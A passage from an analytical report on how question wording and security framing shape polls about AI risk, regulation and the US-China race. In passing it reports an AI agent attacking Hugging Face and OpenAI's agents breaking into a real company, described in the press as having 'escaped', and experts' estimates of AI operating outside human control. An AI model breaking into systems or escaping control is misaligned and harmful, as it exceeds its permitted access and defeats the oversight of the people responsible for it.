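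They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The nuclear war film *The Day After*, which they count as a success, is an obvious counterexample, but they reply that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of other cities. By this reasoning, a warning that hackers could shut down the banks should work better than one about extinction, because people have lived through outages and thefts. This is plausible, but the results for jobs, children and extinction do not establish it.

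People can also agree strongly with a warning and still have little interest in the subject. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious approach to AI. In that poll, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. But when Trippenbach and his colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

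### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of describing a frontier model as a national security matter. To test this, researchers could give all participants the same facts, such as AISI's April results for Claude Mythos Preview. One group would read that companies must therefore repair their software, and the other that China might soon have such a model. Researchers would then ask both groups how dangerous the model is and who should be allowed to use it.

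Experiments would also have to vary who delivers the warning. In GovAI's survey, 49% of those asked about the US military had at least a fair amount of confidence in it to develop AI in the public's interest. The figure was 44% for technology companies, 38% for the NSA and 30% for the civilian government. The same warning might therefore persuade more people if it came from a general than from a commerce secretary.

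An experiment on AI experts comes fairly close to testing the effect of a security argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that each expert read one of four passages, which came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and a WIRED journalist. The passages differ in subject, age and style as well as in what they say about security, so comparing the readers' reactions could not isolate the effect of the security argument.

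In Gallup's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% were against. This premise raised support by 14 points, far more than any message did in the arms-race experiment.

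But the new question also described a different situation. Someone who would not start an arms race but would join one already under way could answer no to the first question and yes to the new one without being swayed by the wording. Gallup did the research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the NSCAI.

### Why the polls on leadership seem to disagree

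Opinion polls appear to show both that Americans want to win the AI race and that they would accept losing it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey from that spring in which 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Because 72% gave a rating of 6 or more, RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a contest the United States had to win.

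RAND's figure counts ratings of 6 or more, and 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale. In the same survey, 56% gave a rating of 8 or more, including 37% who gave a 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of adults called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. The 43% looks much lower than RAND's figure, but the two results are compatible. A writer could make the public sound eager or lukewarm by choosing a different headline number from either survey.

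Neither RAND nor Pew asked what people would give up for the lead in AI. People tend to rate almost everything as important when they don't have to give anything up for it. GovAI had asked Americans to rate the importance of managing 13 problems with AI from 0 to 3. The averages in *Appendix C* ranged from 2.47 to 2.62, with data privacy at the top and an arms race with China near the bottom, only a tenth of a point lower.

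Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a poll by the company Change Research in which most registered voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. Even with that condition, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 survey, most voters also preferred stricter rules even if American firms became less competitive, and most wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

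| Survey | Dates | Sample | Question | Cost mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is US leadership? | None | 72% gave 6 or more out of 10 |
| Swartz, Change Research | 23–28 March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules or competitiveness? | Less competitive US companies | Majority for stricter rules |
| Swartz, Change Research | 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules or the lead? | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
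| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is US leadership? | None | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not important |

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the surveys asked different questions. People can want the United States to lead, as RAND and Pew found, and still prefer safety rules when they have to choose. The question behind the 72% figure did not mention regulation, so the figure does not support politicians who cite it as a mandate for deregulation.

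But the Change Research result is also sensitive to wording. The voters accepted rules that could *potentially* mean losing the lead, while the article's title omits "potentially." "Stricter rules" sounds reasonable, and each person can imagine rules they like. Fewer people might have chosen them if the pollster had described a particular rule and said that China would gain better weapons because of it. Describing an AI accident would probably have had the opposite effect.

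The familiar warning that America is about to fall behind China also conflicts with many Americans' belief that China is already ahead. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were unsure. CAISI's 2025 comparison with DeepSeek had favored American models. The belief that China leads probably predates DeepSeek's success. In an earlier GovAI survey, 53% of those asked about China's AI research rated it above average or best in the world, while 46% of a separate group gave America's those ratings. GovAI suggested that media stories about China catching up might be responsible, but did not test this.

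Concern about Chinese leadership in AI may also have little to do with AI itself. RAND found that people who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership, which it interpreted as a sign that the worry reflects broader views of China. Some people who were worried about China presumably still used Chinese apps. RAND noted that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both major American app stores, and that a third of American adults used the Chinese-owned TikTok despite repeated security warnings.

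### Polls by advocacy groups

Advocacy groups commissioned several of the polls that journalists and legislators can cite. The samples may be sound, but the wording of the questions often includes part of the groups' argument.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, polled 2,076 registered voters on 13–15 February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released R1. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) began one question by stating that China's latest models were "on par with" American ones. It then offered three answers: China's advances threatened national security (47%), they threatened the economy and jobs (30%), or the respondent was not concerned (23%). People who thought American models were still ahead had to accept the premise or skip the question. The poll shows that voters who accept the premise more often choose security than the economy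 as their main worry, but it can't show how many were worried before they read it.

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over building powerful AI as fast as possible. The cautious option mentioned preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. This made national security part of the argument for caution, so the 75% includes both people who wanted protection from enemies and people who wanted slower development for other reasons. In the same poll, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

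In a poll by American Compass, a conservative think tank, 54% said winning the AI race was very or somewhat important, well below the 77% who told Pew that leading in AI was at least somewhat important. Some people may dislike the idea of a race but still want their country to do well, though the polls also differ in other ways.

### Evidence from other countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. The rules varied at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether a government or companies set them, and whether they were national or international. Because people compared whole packages, the researchers could measure how much each feature affected their choices.

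People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a package that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries, though in China it was not statistically significant. Americans had one of the stronger preferences for safety but no clear preference between national and international rules.

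This experiment varied policies, not descriptions of a threat, but one comparison is relevant to security framing. Participants preferred safety over innovation about equally whether they were considering AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. However, Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each subject with a balanced account of benefits and risks. People who had just heard that an enemy was ahead might have chosen differently.

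Hearing that AI is dangerous may also lead some people to want it for their own side. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to killing without human intervention. Support was higher among people who saw more benefits in AI in general, people with more hawkish views on military force and, to the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI. The researchers suggest that some of this last group regard military AI as a strategic necessity.

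If they are right, a warning meant to encourage caution could also increase support for an arms race. But their evidence is correlational, and the risks they asked about were unemployment, voter manipulation, loss of control and threats to humanity's existence, not hostile states. In the arms-race experiment, the warning about war slightly reduced support for military AI. In all nine countries, people were least willing to accept AI that kills without human intervention.

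### What security professionals think

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 security practitioners and AI experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 72% of respondents placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from AI. The public has a similar worry. In a Gallup poll, 87% of Americans said a foreign government was at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within twenty years.

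The professionals worried about losing control of AI as well as about adversaries. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but they disagreed widely, with half of the estimates between 15% and 75%. IST closed the survey the day before Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it, so the answers cannot be a reaction to the headlines about escaped AI.

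IST reports that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they found acceptable. This includes anyone who estimated a 5% risk and was willing to accept 5%, so the figure doesn't establish the claim elsewhere in the report that most experts think the risk already exceeds their threshold.

The professionals in the IST survey leaned towards caution, like most voters in the Change Research poll. They seem closer to the public than to the practitioners who thought governments had overreacted to Mythos. But the IST sample does not represent people who defend computer networks. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who agree to answer over 70 questions about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development,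 supported the survey.

Both groups of professionals saw organisations as the weak point. The practitioners who commented on Mythos said people could not fix flaws fast enough, and IST's respondents named slow responses, legal frameworks and poor coordination as the biggest gaps in defence. Gallup's question about foreign attacks did not let the public express this view.

### Polls before and after April and July 2026

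Change Research finished its 2026 survey on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the survey is a good baseline for measuring whether the announcement changed opinion. If the pollster had repeated the question in May and found six points more support for strict rules, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance alone, but it would not show that security framing had caused the change.

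People who followed the news in April heard both that a model had found thousands of software flaws and that there were warnings about national security. They may have been reacting to the flaws themselves, in which case they would have reacted even if Anthropic had described them in neutral language. The war with Iran was also in the news during those weeks, and it could have made people more anxious about foreign attacks regardless of what they had heard about AI.

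The same difficulty is greater for the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Most people probably learned of it from reports that said the AI had "escaped" or "gone rogue". A poll in August could have measured the combined effect of the attack and those words, but not the separate effect of each. Interviewing the same people before and after the attack would rule out differences between two samples, but it still would not separate the two effects.

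The survey in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found more support for AI regulation in 2023 than in 2022. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and prominent researchers began warning that AI could cause human extinction. The officials may have changed their minds because of the warnings, because they had tried ChatGPT, or because constituents had started asking about it.

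Pew's survey of 22–28 June coincided with the ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models and the false reports that the NSA had confirmed a breach, but without a comparable earlier result, it cannot show whether opinion changed. Even an unchanged average would not have ruled out an effect, because the same alarming story might persuade some people that America must move faster and others that it must slow down.
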